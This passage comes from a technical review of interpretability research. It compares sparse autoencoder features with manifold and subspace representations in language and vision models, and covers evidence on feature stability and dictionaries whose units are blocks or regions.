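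Bhalla and colleagues plotted the strength of each SAE's ten most important features for years against the year. These plots are like the tuning curves neuroscientists use to show how a neuron responds to a changing stimulus. Each feature's strength rose and fell smoothly, and the ranges of different features overlapped. In most SAEs, some features responded to the last digit, and so became active every ten years, while others carried information about the decade. For the days of the week, different features dominated different parts of the loop, and the boundaries between those parts depended on the type of SAE.

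The paper classes the overall pattern as dilution, but the features for years are still meaningful. A feature for years ending in 7, for example, is active at points all along the helix and is easy to describe. It resembles the last-digit features that Lindsey and colleagues found when studying addition in Haiku, and its period of ten is one of those that Kantamneni and Tegmark found in representations of numbers. For some questions about dates, a year's last digit and decade may be more useful than its position on a curve.

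The SAEs also retain much of the geometry. When the researchers rebuilt a manifold from more and more features, each added feature filled in a roughly straight piece until the full shape appeared. Positions on a given manifold were much more consistent across SAEs than individual features were. Bhalla and colleagues argue more generally that an SAE which reconstructs activations well must preserve their geometry. That is true of a perfect reconstruction, but an SAE that misses 15% of the variance could lose a small curve entirely, so the reconstructed shapes are better evidence of preserved geometry than the overall reconstruction score.

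### Putting the pieces back together

If features hold pieces of a manifold, a researcher who doesn't already know the variable has to work out which pieces belong together. Engels and colleagues linked every pair of features whose directions had a cosine above a threshold, and treated each connected set as a group. This works on a finely divided circle. In a ring of 24 features, neighbours have a cosine of 0.97, so links connect the whole ring even though opposite features point in opposite directions. The method fails on the four axis features, whose cosines are all 0 or −1. In general, features that serve as separate coordinates for one manifold need not point in similar directions.

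Bhalla and colleagues instead looked at which features are active together. Simple counts can mislead. Features for snow and for ski lifts might often be active together only because both appear in passages about winter holidays. To separate direct links from indirect ones, the researchers used an Ising model, which physicists developed to describe magnets made of many interacting parts. Each feature i has a state sᵢ, which is +1 when the feature is active and −1 when it is not. The probability of a whole pattern of states is

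p(s) ∝ exp(Σ Jᵢⱼsᵢsⱼ + Σ hᵢsᵢ)

where the first sum runs over pairs of features. The number hᵢ accounts for how often feature i is active overall. The coupling Jᵢⱼ measures the link between two features after allowing for all the others, so it should be near zero for snow and ski lifts if a feature for winter holidays explains why they coincide. A positive coupling means that two features tend to be active together, and a negative one means that they tend to exclude each other.

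Captured manifolds should produce mostly positive couplings, and shattered ones mostly negative. A strong coupling of either sign is therefore evidence that two features belong to the same manifold. The researchers ignored the signs, used a standard algorithm to find groups of strongly coupled features, and kept the groups whose strengths varied mainly along a few dimensions.

They compared this measure with four others on nine features from Llama, three each for colours, days and temperature. The Ising couplings clearly separated the features into their three groups, and so did a much simpler measure, the probability that one feature is active given that another is. The similarity of the features' directions did not separate them clearly. The test was tiny, and it doesn't show that the full Ising model is worth the extra calculation.

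When the researchers applied the method to a whole BatchTopK dictionary, it recovered manifolds for temperature, colours and political bias without being given those variables. It also found a previously undescribed manifold that tracks the degree of measurement error and imprecision in scientific writing. This is the most attractive result in the paper, because nobody had to think of the variable first. The researchers present the method as a way to generate hypotheses, and they did not test whether Llama uses this manifold.

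Peng and colleagues interpret similar findings in terms of discrete features. They recover manifolds for months and colours by applying PCA to the activation strengths of a few SAE features, and attribute the shapes to correlations between the features' activations rather than to similarity between their directions. On this view, features remain the basic units, and a manifold is a pattern in how they activate together. Regrouping features isn't enough to show which of the two interpretations is right, because the relevant features would be statistically linked under both.

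### One curve with 23 labels

Goodfire's clearest example of structure that can be hard to see in a list of features is a manifold of words that rhyme, or nearly rhyme, with "-ore". It runs from perfect rhymes such as "door", through near-rhymes such as "car", to poor rhymes such as "wire". Goodfire found the manifold with an unsupervised method and listed the 23 SAE features that reconstruct it. The features' automatically generated labels fall into four groups.

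| What the labels describe | Features | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Parts of words that contain "or" | 12 | "Hor", "Mor", "Port", "morph" |
| Particular words or word families that contain "or" | 5 | "correlation", "absorption", "Corporate" |
| Another part of a word | 1 | "Marg" |
| Something with no obvious connection | 5 | XML tags, triangles, human evolution |

No label mentions rhyme or sound. A researcher who came across the feature for "correlation" would take it to be about statistics. Even the full list suggests spelling rather than sound, since 17 of the 23 labels point to the letters "or", while the curve orders words by the sound of their endings. But Goodfire goes too far in calling the pieces "apparently-unrelated", because anyone who saw all 23 labels together would notice the repeated spelling. A label also may not capture everything its feature responds to. An automatic labeller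 describes what a feature's examples have in common, so it may miss a weaker response to rhyming words. As with the measurement manifold, Goodfire doesn't show that the model uses this curve, for instance when it writes verse.

The temperature features in Llama show the same problem in a milder form. In Goodfire's *Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry?*, one feature is labeled "Cold weather and its effects" and another has a label about extreme heat. Both labels are accurate, and a reader could easily guess that they belong to one scale. But the reader couldn't tell from a list of such labels whether Llama places the temperatures between them in order, or how far apart it places them.

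The main failure here therefore comes from reading features one at a time. The SAEs keep much of the geometry but scatter it across features, whose individual labels are often correct but incomplete. The same was true of Haiku's counting features. But the choice of variables limits what Bhalla and colleagues can conclude about units of explanation. They chose nine variables that they expected to vary continuously, and mostly wrote prompts in which little else changed. The experiment shows what SAEs do to such variables, but it doesn't estimate how much of Llama's activity represents them.

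### How far to trust the groups

Reading features in groups helps only if the groups are right, and Bhalla and colleagues call recovering them after training "possible but unreliable." Many features respond to more than one variable, which blurs the pattern of joint activity. Groups should also stand out best when their couplings are mostly positive or mostly negative, but in dilution, which the researchers found in Llama, the signs are mixed. The method is therefore weakest where they most need it. They recommend it as a workaround until researchers have dictionaries whose units are geometric objects, and Goodfire agrees that processing SAE directions after training is probably not the most efficient approach.

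A separate test by Jerpelea and Ananthram (2026), in *A Deeper Analysis of Block-Sparse Featurizers*, gives some idea of the size of the problem. They built artificial activations from 64 line segments and 64 curved manifolds in 128 dimensions, then measured how well an SAE recovered each shape from the best single feature and from groups of features formed by two methods. In one version of the data the shapes were combined independently, and in the other some tended to appear together, as concepts do in real text.

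| Method | Average R², independent | Average R², correlated |
|---|---|---|
| Single SAE features | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| Grouping by ValuePCA | 0.60 | 0.41 |
| Grouping by partial correlation | 0.65 | 0.59 |

Grouping helped considerably, but even the better method left more than a third of the variance unexplained. Correlated concepts almost cancelled the benefit of ValuePCA, because features from different manifolds looked as if they belonged together. Partial correlation was much less affected. Like the Ising model, it measures the link between two features after allowing for the others, so this result supports Bhalla and colleagues' reasoning for choosing the Ising model, although that model did less well in practice. Jerpelea and Ananthram had tried a similar analysis on SAEs for vision models, and report no "great success" with it or with several other ways of regrouping features.

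## Whether learned dictionaries are stable: atomic features and reproducible subspaces

If features are the basic units of a network, two SAEs trained on the same activations should learn the same ones. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs that differed only in the random seed used to set their starting weights. They matched the features of two dictionaries one to one and counted a pair as shared if its cosine similarity was at least 0.7 in both the encoder and the decoder. Two dictionaries of 32,768 features for the small language model Pythia-160M shared 42% of their features, and two dictionaries of 131,072 features for Llama 3 8B shared 30%.

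Some of the features without a partner are meaningful. One responds to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and a researcher who had trained only the other SAE would have missed it. Across nine runs on Pythia, about 35% of the features in a dictionary appeared in none of the other eight. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE is a useful way of dividing up activation space, not a list of the features a model truly uses. They mention curved representations as a possible cause of the mismatch, since each run might divide the same curve differently.

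Changing the size of a dictionary also changes its features. In feature splitting, a general feature in a small SAE is replaced by several specific ones in a larger SAE. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) gives the example of a punctuation feature that splits into separate features for question marks, full stops and commas. The larger dictionary then has no feature for punctuation in general. In absorption, the general feature remains but fails to activate on some of the inputs it should cover. For example, a feature for words that begin with L stays off for "lion" because a more specific feature already covers that word. *A is for Absorption* (2024) found more absorption in the wider and sparser of Google's Gemma Scope SAEs. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025) reports that some features in a larger SAE combine several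 from a smaller one, so a larger dictionary is not simply a finer version of a smaller one.

### The atomic theory

Peng and colleagues offer the strongest current defence of discrete features. They argue that dictionaries would vary in just these ways if the features were real but the dictionaries were too small to hold them all. They postulate that the linear representation hypothesis holds exactly, with at most K "atomic" features per input, and that the features' directions satisfy

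‖Av‖ ≥ γ‖v‖ for every v with at most 2K nonzero entries

A is the matrix of directions and γ is a positive constant. This condition means two different lists of strengths, each with at most K active features, can't produce the same activation. Their difference has at most 2K nonzero entries, so A can't map it to zero.

The uniqueness theorem of Peng and colleagues, which rules out any equally economical rival dictionary, also requires richness, meaning that every combination of K features must occur, with strengths varied enough to fill the space those features span. If a rival describes the activations exactly with K features per input, then for each combination of K atomic features, some K of the rival's directions must span the same space. Two combinations that share only one feature span spaces that meet only along that feature's direction, so the rival must contain that direction too.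 Peng and colleagues verified their theorems with the proof checker Lean.

A real SAE is probably much smaller than the full list of atomic features, so the theorem that matters in practice is what they call the recovery principle. Suppose that an SAE has m features, the right limit on how many can be active, and a loss within a constant factor of the best possible. It will then contain a close match for atomic feature i whenever

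pᵢ ≥ C × T(m)

where pᵢ is the fraction of inputs that activate feature i, T(m) is the sum of these fractions over every feature outside the m most common, and C is a constant that doesn't depend on m. As the dictionary grows, T(m) shrinks and the SAE recovers more of the list, starting with the most common features. The guarantee is weak. If the frequency of the i-th feature falls as 1/i², the number of features it covers grows only as the square root of m, so doubling that number takes a dictionary four times as large. SAEs recovered a much larger share in the researchers' simulations.

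The theory also explains splitting. Suppose every text about a cat activates features for "pet" and "cat", and every text about a dog activates "pet" and "dog". An SAE with room for only two features does best with one direction for pet plus cat and another for pet plus dog, so no feature is active for pets in general. With room for three, it can learn all three atomic features, including "pet". But each text then needs two active features instead of one, so it can do this only if the limit on active features is loose enough.

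*How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (Dorrell, 2026) concludes that an SAE that penalises the sum of feature strengths has to split such hierarchies, because in an optimal dictionary no feature is active only when another one is. The penalty favours a single direction for "pet" plus "cat" for the same reason that it favours directions between the axes of a circle. This seems to conflict with the result of Peng and colleagues, but the two are compatible because Peng and colleagues limit the number of active features, not their total strength. Dorrell also shows that a wide enough dictionary with the sum penalty gives every distinct direction in the data its own feature. Whether a growing dictionary settles on a fixed set of features therefore depends on the kind of sparsity as well as on the network.

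### Three tests on embedding models

Peng and colleagues derived three predictions and tested them on two embedding models, gemini-embedding-2 and llama-embed-nemotron-8b, which turn a whole text into one vector for search and comparison. They trained SAEs of nine sizes, from 512 to 131,072 features, on about 90 million embeddings.

The first prediction is that many features of a small SAE will have matches in every larger one. In the 4,096-feature dictionaries, 72.6% of the directions for Gemini and 69.4% for Nemotron had such matches, defined as a cosine of at least 0.7. At 32,768 features, 48.5% and 38.9% did. Common features were more likely to persist, as the theory implies. In dictionaries of 16,384 to 65,536 features, a randomly chosen persistent feature was more common than a randomly chosen non-persistent one 80% to 92% of the time.

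To test the second prediction, that SAEs trained on different data will share features, they used five mixtures of datasets. Between 26% and 59% of directions matched across pairs of SAEs, while the match rate for PCA directions was mostly near zero and never above 15%. Eight of the ten pairs of mixtures share at least one dataset, so the SAE range probably overstates somewhat how many features SAEs trained on different data share. But the PCA directions came from the same mixtures, so overlapping data does not by itself produce matching directions.

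A cosine threshold of 0.7 is lenient because it allows two directions to be 45 degrees apart. If two SAEs each covered the same circle with 24 evenly spaced features, every feature in one would lie within 7.5 degrees of a feature in the other, even if the two sets had nothing else in common. We could not tell from such matches whether the features are basic. Peng and colleagues help to rule them out with a stricter count, which accepts a pair only if neither feature has another partner above the threshold. This would exclude a finely divided circle. The range across datasets barely changed, to between 25% and 57%, so most of the shared directions are well separated from their neighbours.

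The third prediction is that large enough SAEs will recover both general and specific features. The researchers tested it on the first letters of English words, the countries and continents of cities, and the classification of species. Average recovery was best in the two largest dictionaries at every level of all three hierarchies. The feature for words beginning with "a" most clearly shows the predicted loss and return. The table gives the percentage of words in each group that activated this feature.

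| Features in dictionary | "ab…" | "ah…" | "ap…" | "as…" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 96 | 100 | 88 | 99 |
| 2,048 | 24 | 100 | 34 | 39 |
| 131,072 | 95 | 100 | 93 | 98 |

In the middle dictionary, separate features for words beginning with "ab", "ap" and "as" had largely replaced the general feature. The dip disappeared when the researchers allowed the smaller SAEs as many active features as the largest ones, so too tight a limit on active features may be the main cause of splitting. Such a limit could also explain the absorption in Gemma Scope, but the embedding experiments can't confirm that. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* adds that researchers have measured absorption against directions from supervised probes, not the model's own units, so a high rate doesn't prove that a dictionary has misdescribed the model.

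Small dictionaries can also mix concepts that only share a word. One feature in the 4,096-feature Gemini dictionary responds to mathematical transforms, electrical transformers and the Transformers films. Peng and colleagues call such a mixture a molecule and decompose it into separate features from the largest dictionary. The decomposition is plausible but partly circular, because it uses one SAE's features as proxies for the atoms whose existence is in question.

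### How discrete features could trace a curve

Peng and colleagues needed very few features from the largest Gemini dictionary to recover the manifolds from activation strengths alone. They used twelve month features for the 366 dates of a leap year, embedded as short strings such as "February 29", and eight colour features for 374 colours.

For the strengths of the twelve month features to trace a loop in calendar order, neighbouring features have to overlap. The last days of December, for instance, might activate "December" strongly and "January" weakly. The relative strengths then act as a coordinate along the loop, as they do for Haiku's counting features. If every date activated only its own month's feature, always at the same strength, all twelve months would be equally far apart and nothing would place December next to January.

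A dictionary of discrete features can therefore represent a curve, but the plot would look much the same if the SAE had split a real curve into twelve pieces. The researchers also chose the features by inspection, knowing which variables they wanted to reconstruct.

### Features that change and subspaces that recur

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, looked more closely at the features that fail to reappear. They trained 96 SAEs on the residual stream of GPT-2 small, using the same activations in the same order and varying only the starting weights. Each SAE had 16,384 features, with 64 active at a time. For each feature, they calculated the fraction of the other 95 dictionaries that contained a direction whose cosine similarity to it was at least 0.7. They called a feature stable if this fraction was at least 95% and unstable if it was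 at most 5%.

The average was about 75%, and most features were near the top or bottom of the range. Roughly half were stable and a tenth unstable. The unstable features were active on 0.18% of tokens on average, against 0.44% for the stable ones, and tended to respond to spelling. Their automatic labels describe words starting with "Tor" or containing "wr", while typical stable features respond to phrases such as "so as to" and "no longer". The researchers compared deleting a set of stable features with deleting four times as many unstable ones, which more than made up for the unstable features' lower frequency. Deleting the stable features did much more damage to both the reconstruction and GPT-2's predictions.

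Gerasimov and colleagues also repeated the procedure on a GPT-2 with random weights. The fraction of stable features fell sharply, which is good evidence that stable features reflect something the network has learned. Automatic labels for the random network's features could still score highly.

They then tested whether the unstable features occupy the same region of activation space in each run. They took the main directions spanned by one dictionary's unstable features and measured how much of a second dictionary's unstable features those directions could account for. The first dictionary's directions accounted for nearly as much as the second dictionary's own main directions did. The unstable features therefore span largely the same subspace in each run, even though the individual features change with the seed.

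The subspace is large, however. By a measure called effective rank, the unstable features fill about 450 to 500 of GPT-2's 768 dimensions, compared with about 620 for an equal number of stable features. Even a random subspace of 475 dimensions would contain, on average, 62% of any vector's squared length. The result therefore does not identify small planes, like the one that contains an ideal month circle, or show that each recurs while the features within it rotate.

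Gerasimov and colleagues demonstrated that mechanism only in artificial data. They generated activations in 32 dimensions from 100 directions, 80 of which could point anywhere while the other 20 lay in one plane. SAEs recovered the 80 almost perfectly. The features for the other 20 reappeared only about a quarter of the time, although the plane itself was recognisable from run to run. Those 20 directions were also discrete features, so unstable features in a recurring subspace can come from separate features packed into too few dimensions as well as from a continuous variable. The researchers present the mechanism as one source of instability and don't claim that it explains every unstable feature.

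Stability is also limited as evidence because a feature can recur in every run if the training objective favours it, even if the model does not use it as a unit. SAEs that penalise the sum of strengths were by far the most stable type in this study, with only 0.3% of features unstable, though at a similar sparsity they explained 83% of the variance, compared with 89% for the main design. Dorrell's proof shows that these same SAEs must split a hierarchy whether or not the model does.

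Even SAEs with the same dictionary and the same accuracy can activate different features on the same input, as Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026) prove in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*. When they trained pairs of SAEs on Pythia-160M, matched directions had an average cosine similarity of 0.81. The sets of active features overlapped much less, equivalent to sharing about 23 of the 40 features active on each token. A list of the features active in a single activation will therefore probably differ between training runs.

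### Whether the results conflict

The results conflict less than the papers' titles suggest. Peng and colleagues also compared seeds, and their figures fit a pattern in the other studies. All the figures below use a cosine threshold of 0.7, though Paulo and Belrose also applied it to the encoder, which lowers their numbers somewhat. The smallest dictionary comes from *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025), which used it to classify the sentences in a model's reasoning.

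| Model | Type | Features in dictionary | Matched in another run |
|---|---|---|---|
| ORZ-7B | Generative | 15 | 93% |
| Gemini | Embedding | 512 | 92% |
| Gemini | Embedding | 4,096 | 87% |
| GPT-2 small | Generative | 16,384 | 75% |
| Gemini | Embedding | 32,768 | 54% |
| Pythia-160M | Generative | 32,768 | 42% |
| Llama 3 8B | Generative | 131,072 | 30% |

Much of the apparent disagreement comes from differences in dictionary size. Studies will find that features are stable in small dictionaries but not in large ones, whichever type of model they use.

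The number of stable features can also rise while their share stays flat or falls. In the middle layer of GPT-2 that Gerasimov and colleagues studied most, the share of stable features stayed close to 44% as the dictionary grew from 16,384 to 65,536 features, so their number rose from about 7,300 to 28,300. In one layer of Pythia, the share of unstable features jumped from 6% to 47%, but the number of stable ones still more than doubled. The recovery principle predicts this growth, seen here in the residual streams of generative models, which Peng and colleagues left as a next step. This support is only indirect, because Gerasimov and colleagues compared dictionaries of the same size and didn't check whether the stable features of a small one survive in a larger one.

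The dispute is about the features that fail to recur. On the atomic theory, they are rare atoms or molecules, and a large enough dictionary with the right sparsity will resolve them. On the other view, some are arbitrary choices of axes within a shared subspace, and a larger dictionary will not make them stable. More training alone does not eliminate the unstable features. In GPT-2, their share levelled off at about 8% after 10 billion tokens.

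The type of model may matter more here than for the percentages. An embedding model summarises what a text is about, and topics such as jazz or potatoes suit a list of features. A generative model also keeps track of quantities as it writes, such as the number of characters in the current line. Most of the best evidence for curves comes from variables like this, and the three tests of the atomic theory didn't include any.

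The theorems also don't cover such variables. Any two opposite points on a circle centred on the origin add up to zero. If each point were a sum of at most K features, adding the two sums would give a combination of at most 2K features that equals zero. Strengths can't be negative, so they couldn't cancel, and the condition on A forbids such a combination. If a constant vector shifts the circle away from the origin, three features can represent it exactly, but all three are then active at almost every position. That violates richness, which requires every combination of features to occur. It also violates the recovery principle's condition that, for any two features, each must sometimes appear without the other. *Position* (2025), a paper on the consistency of SAE features, notes that the older theory of dictionary learning relied on similar requirements, namely varied strengths and a well-behaved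 set of directions.

The recovery principle can apply to the months if the model stores them as twelve separate features, but not if it stores them as positions on a loop. Separate features would still break the richness condition, but each one appears without the others, which is enough for the recovery principle. The theory can't be used to decide which way the model stores the months.

Stable features wouldn't settle the choice between discrete features and population geometry either. Nelson and colleagues picture an SAE as covering a curved surface with flat patches. They prove that independent runs will produce nearly the same patches if the reconstruction is accurate enough, the active directions are distinct enough and the features occur in varied enough combinations. Under those conditions, a dictionary could be reproducible even though it describes a curved surface.

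An experiment could separate the two views by comparing real variables with artificial signals whose structure is known. Researchers could take residual-stream activations from a language model and add two signals in unused directions, one made of discrete features and the other a point moving around a circle. They would then train SAEs of many sizes, with several limits on active features and many seeds, and record how many features represent each signal as the dictionary grows and whether the boundaries between those features fall in the same places in every run. The same measurements on real variables, such as the day of the week or the character count, would show which artificial signal each one resembles. If a variable is made of atomic features, their number should level off and the boundaries should agree. If it is continuous, the number may keep rising and the boundaries may shift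 while the subspace stays the same. The artificial circle would test this expectation by showing how this type of SAE represents a curve. Haiku's counting features hint at a fixed division, because three dictionaries of different sizes divided the line similarly. We would need an artificial curve for comparison to tell whether that division comes from Haiku or from how its dictionaries were trained.

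## Dictionaries whose units are subspaces or manifolds

If a subspace recurs across training runs while the features inside it change, a dictionary could use the subspace as its unit. Several research teams proposed such dictionaries in 2025 and 2026. As with SAEs, researchers can use these dictionaries to find variables nobody thought to look for, but they don't have to regroup features after training. The dictionaries differ from one another mainly in the shape they assume a concept will have.

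### Selecting blocks by length

The Block-Sparse Featurizers (BSFs) of Fel and colleagues are close relatives of the ordinary SAE. Their directions come in blocks of b, and the directions in a block together span a flat subspace with b dimensions. A BSF handles an activation in four steps:

1. A linear encoder computes b numbers for every block. These numbers are the block's code.
2. The BSF calculates the length of each code, which is the square root of the sum of its squared entries.
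3. It keeps the k longest codes whole and sets all the others to zero.
4. A linear decoder multiplies each remaining number by its direction and adds up the results.

Suppose there are three blocks of two directions, with codes (0.9, 1.2), (1.4, 0.1) and (0.3, 0.2). An SAE that keeps the two largest numbers would keep 1.4 from the second block and 1.2 from the first, splitting both blocks. The point in the first block would move from (0.9, 1.2), at an angle of 53 degrees, to (0, 1.2), at 90 degrees. If that block held a circle of months, the date would be off by more than a month. A BSF that keeps one block also keeps two numbers, but it selects the block with the greatest length. The lengths are 1.50, 1.40 and 0.36, so it keeps (0.9, 1.2) whole and preserves the position on the circle.

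It does so less accurately. If all six directions are perpendicular, the squared error is the sum of the squares of the discarded numbers, which is 0.95 for the SAE and 2.10 for the BSF. Ordinary selection can keep any combination of numbers, so its error is never larger when the directions are perpendicular. A BSF is worth using only if the numbers in a block belong together.

BSFs also drop the ReLU, so codes can be negative. In a block with two perpendicular directions, only a quarter of a circle around the origin has both coordinates positive. A ReLU would push the other points onto the axes or to zero. Without the ReLU, two directions cover the whole circle, whereas an ordinary SAE needs at least three.

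Because blocks are selected by length, training doesn't favor any axis within a block. Rotating the axes changes the individual numbers but not the length or the reconstruction. To interpret a block, researchers apply PCA to its contributions after training. The length shows how strongly the concept is present, and the PCA coordinates show which version of it is present.

Fel and colleagues tested three versions of the method:

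- The vanilla BSF learns its encoder and decoder separately.
- The Grassmannian BSF makes the directions within each block perpendicular and uses the same directions for encoding and decoding, apart from one overall scale.
- The group lasso BSF shortens every code by a learned threshold instead of keeping a fixed number. With a threshold of 0.5, the code (0.9, 1.2) becomes (0.6, 0.8), which has the same angle, and (0.3, 0.2) becomes zero.

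They also derived block selection from a probability model. Suppose each block is active with the same probability, independently of the others, its code is equally likely to lie anywhere in a ball, and the activation contains some random noise. The most probable codes are then the ones that minimise

½‖x − zD‖² + λ × (number of active blocks)

The penalty is λ for each active block, wherever the block's code lies. Penalising the sum of strengths creates an incentive to cover a circle with extra directions, and a fixed penalty per block removes that incentive. The derivation assumes that activations have a block structure, so it can't show that they do. It also assumes a ball rather than a curve. A BSF learns the flat space that contains a manifold, and the curve appears only when researchers plot the codes. Training doesn't prevent a block from holding several unrelated features instead.

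### Recovering known shapes

Fel and colleagues first tried the method on artificial activations in 128 dimensions. They built 128 shapes, half of them line segments and half curved shapes such as circles, spheres and helices, and made each activation by adding together points from four of the shapes. For each shape, they found the block whose activity best predicted the shape's presence, then measured how well that block alone could reconstruct the shape's contribution.

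| Method | Average R² |
|---|---|
| Best possible, given the true subspaces | 0.99 |
| The three BSFs | 0.93 to 0.97 |
| SMixAE | 0.71 |
| Ordinary TopK SAE | 0.53 |
| Mixture of factor analysers | 0.38 |

The SAE did badly even though it could use as many features per shape as the shape's embedding dimension. Regrouping features, as Jerpelea and Ananthram did on similar data, is not a full substitute for BSFs either. But the test favours BSFs because its data follow the formula they are based on. The data had no noise, the shapes occurred independently, and none needed more than three dimensions. The result shows that training can find blocks when they exist, which the theory alone didn't guarantee.

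### What blocks find in vision models

The main test on a real model used DINOv3, a vision model trained on unlabeled images. Fel and colleagues trained 288 BSFs on its final-layer activations, with blocks of 1 to 32 directions. A block of one direction is an ordinary SAE feature, except that its strength can be negative. Reconstruction improved whenever they added blocks, allowed more to be active or made them larger, so they couldn't use reconstruction to choose the best block size.

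They therefore turned to description length, the number of bits needed to transmit an activation to a chosen accuracy. This total includes the bits for which blocks are active, their codes, the remaining error, and a share of the dictionary itself. To choose the accuracy, they rounded DINOv3's activations more and more coarsely and checked how well linear probes still worked. Performance on image classification and segmentation barely dropped until R² fell below about 0.8, but depth estimation needed an R² of about 0.9.

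Listing what is active takes fewer bits with blocks. Naming 32 active blocks out of 8,192 takes about 298 bits. If each block has three directions, an SAE with the same directions would have to name 96 out of 24,576, which takes about 902 bits. Larger blocks also leave less error but require more numbers to be transmitted. For the Grassmannian BSF at an R² of 0.8, blocks of two to four directions gave the shortest descriptions, which were shorter than the SAE's at every dictionary size.

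This comparison is less decisive than it sounds. Each published curve holds the number of blocks fixed, so a dictionary with blocks of three has three times as many directions as the SAE on the same curve. Listing the active blocks takes the same description length in both, so any saving must come from smaller error. For the vanilla BSF, the best block size ranged from one to three, so in some settings no larger block did better than single directions. Fel and colleagues note that the minima are shallow and trust only the general tendency.

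They then measured how much of a block the model's activations fill, mainly using stable rank, which is usually defined as the total variance divided by the variance along the strongest direction. It equals 1 if a block uses only one direction and 16 if it uses sixteen equally. In blocks of 16, the average stable rank was about 3. In their post *Uncovering Neural Geometry in Vision Models With Block-Sparse Featurizers*, Fel, Kowal and Byun report that stable rank rarely exceeds 4 and conclude that most concepts in these vision models have two to four dimensions.

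The number depends heavily on the measure. Suppose the strongest direction in a block has a variance of 1 and the other fifteen have 0.15 each. The stable rank is 3.25, even though all sixteen directions are in use. The effective rank, which gives more weight to the weaker directions, is about 12. By effective rank, the vanilla and Grassmannian blocks in DINOv3 use about 10 of their 16 dimensions, and the group lasso blocks use about 3. It is therefore safer to say that a few directions dominate each block than that concepts are three-dimensional.

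Many of the blocks are easy to recognise. One covers arches, with different regions for the bottom and top of an arch, and another runs from leafy cabbage to cauliflower florets. At 64 active blocks, maps of where each concept appears in an image were about five times smoother with blocks of four than with single features. Blocks also detected particular classes of object better than single features did. Some of that advantage comes from the scoring, because the researchers fitted the best direction within a block for each class, which is not possible with a single feature.

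The researchers rendered twelve three-dimensional models under a moving artificial sun to find blocks for a physical variable. One block tracked the amount of light reaching the object and another tracked the volume of shadow, whatever the object was. However, the first block tracked light through the length of its code, which is a single number, so one ordinary feature might have done the same. Fel and colleagues expect an SAE to split lighting into many features, but they report no comparison for this case.

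The last tests used Stable Diffusion XL, a text-to-image model. The researchers prompted it for a pretzel and held the pretzel block at various values it takes on real activations. Each value gave a differently twisted pretzel. For hats and cups of coffee, they fitted a flexible grid to the cloud of codes and generated an image at every point. Neighbouring images resembled each other, though the grid's axes had no clear meaning. These examples illustrate control within a concept, but they don't show that blocks steer better than SAE features, because the tests included no score or comparison. The same method also groups a well-known set of curve detectors in an older vision model into one block.

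### Subspace groups in language models

Dalili and Mahdavi applied much the same idea to language models. Their Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoder (SASA) also selects groups of directions by length and has no ReLU. It adds a penalty on the nuclear norm of each group's combined encoder-decoder map, which is the sum of the factors by which the map stretches its main directions. The penalty encourages each group to use only the dimensions it needs, so that groups of the same size can represent concepts with different numbers of dimensions.

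For a single concept spread evenly over a sphere, they prove that every best solution uses one group if the group is large enough and the penalty is moderate. This is the opposite of their result for ordinary SAEs, where adding directions always helps. They haven't extended the proof to activations that contain several concepts.

In GPT-2 small, they compared SASA with three types of SAE that had the same number of directions and about 120 active numbers per token. SASA used 4,096 groups of six directions, with 20 groups active at a time. The table gives the best result from the three SAEs on each measure.

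| Measure | Best SAE | SASA |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2's predictive performance kept after reconstruction | 99.7% | 98.7% |
| First-letter features fully absorbed (lower is better) | 21.4% | 8.7% |
| Average absorption for concept families (lower is better) | 46.4% | 23.9% |
| Accuracy in identifying the member of a family | 68.9% | 86.2% |
| Score for automatic labels | 88.4% | 83.2% |

The concept families include weekdays, colours, countries and animals. To test whether a unit encodes the particular member as well as the family, Dalili and Mahdavi trained a classifier on the codes of one SASA group or of up to six SAE features. The classifier identified the particular weekday or country far more often from the SASA group. This is strong evidence for the practical value of groups, because both methods were allowed the same number of directions and the test used natural text. However, SASA's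 reconstruction loses about four times as much of GPT-2's predictive performance as the best SAE's. The training conditions also differed, since SASA's training used normalised inputs and a gradual warm-up and the SAEs' training did not.

The groups also affect behaviour. In Mistral 7B, deleting the subspace of the month group reduced the probability of a month name from 86% to 41% in a context that called for one. Adding a vector from that group raised the probability from 6% to 79% where a month name was unlikely. The 41% that remained after the deletion suggests that the group does not contain all the information the model uses to predict when a month name comes next.

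### One region at a time

A mixture of factor analysers (MFA) starts from a different picture. Shafran, Ronen and colleagues (2026), in *From Directions to Regions*, divide activation space into thousands of regions, each with its own centre and its own main directions of variation. An activation in region r is approximately

x = μᵣ + Wᵣz

Here μᵣ is the centre, the columns of Wᵣ are the region's directions, and z is the position relative to the centre. The model calculates the probability that each region produced the activation. Shafran and colleagues trained mixtures with up to 32,000 regions on Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 2B, with ten directions per region.

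The mixture assumes that each activation comes from one region, whereas a BSF adds several blocks together. This explains the mixture's poor score on the artificial shapes. There are about 10.7 million ways to choose four shapes out of 128, and the mixture would need a separate region for each. When Fel and colleagues kept the mixture's subspaces but allowed several to be added together, its R² rose from 0.38 to 0.88.

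Even so, the mixture works well on real language models. Shafran and colleagues changed parts of the mixture and checked the model's answers to test whether those parts could locate information the model uses. For the continent of a city, the mixture scored 86% in Gemma, compared with 72% for an SAE and 84% for a leading method trained on labelled examples. The centres alone were enough for this task, but for the position of the right answer in a multiple-choice question, accuracy fell from 80% to 39% without the directions inside the regions. The local geometry therefore matters only for some variables.

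Moving activations towards a centre also steered Gemma about twice as well as SAE features did, on a score combining relevance and fluency, but simple prompting did better still. The test may favour this method, because moving towards a centre replaces part of the whole activation, including whatever else the model was representing. The prompt was only "I think that", so there was little other information to lose.

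A concept often spans several regions. Of the regions examined, 61% shared a theme with at least one of their three nearest neighbours. Separate regions for happiness and surprise, for example, belong to a larger neighbourhood of emotions. A mixture can therefore split a curved concept into patches, much as an SAE splits it into features, although each patch has more dimensions than a feature.

Lu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders, Again?*, also assume a union of manifolds, with each point on one of them. They prove that their model's best solutions recover certain structures of this kind. *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning* learns its subspaces with another objective, which brings neighbouring points closer together within each subspace.

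### Squares, hierarchies and symmetries

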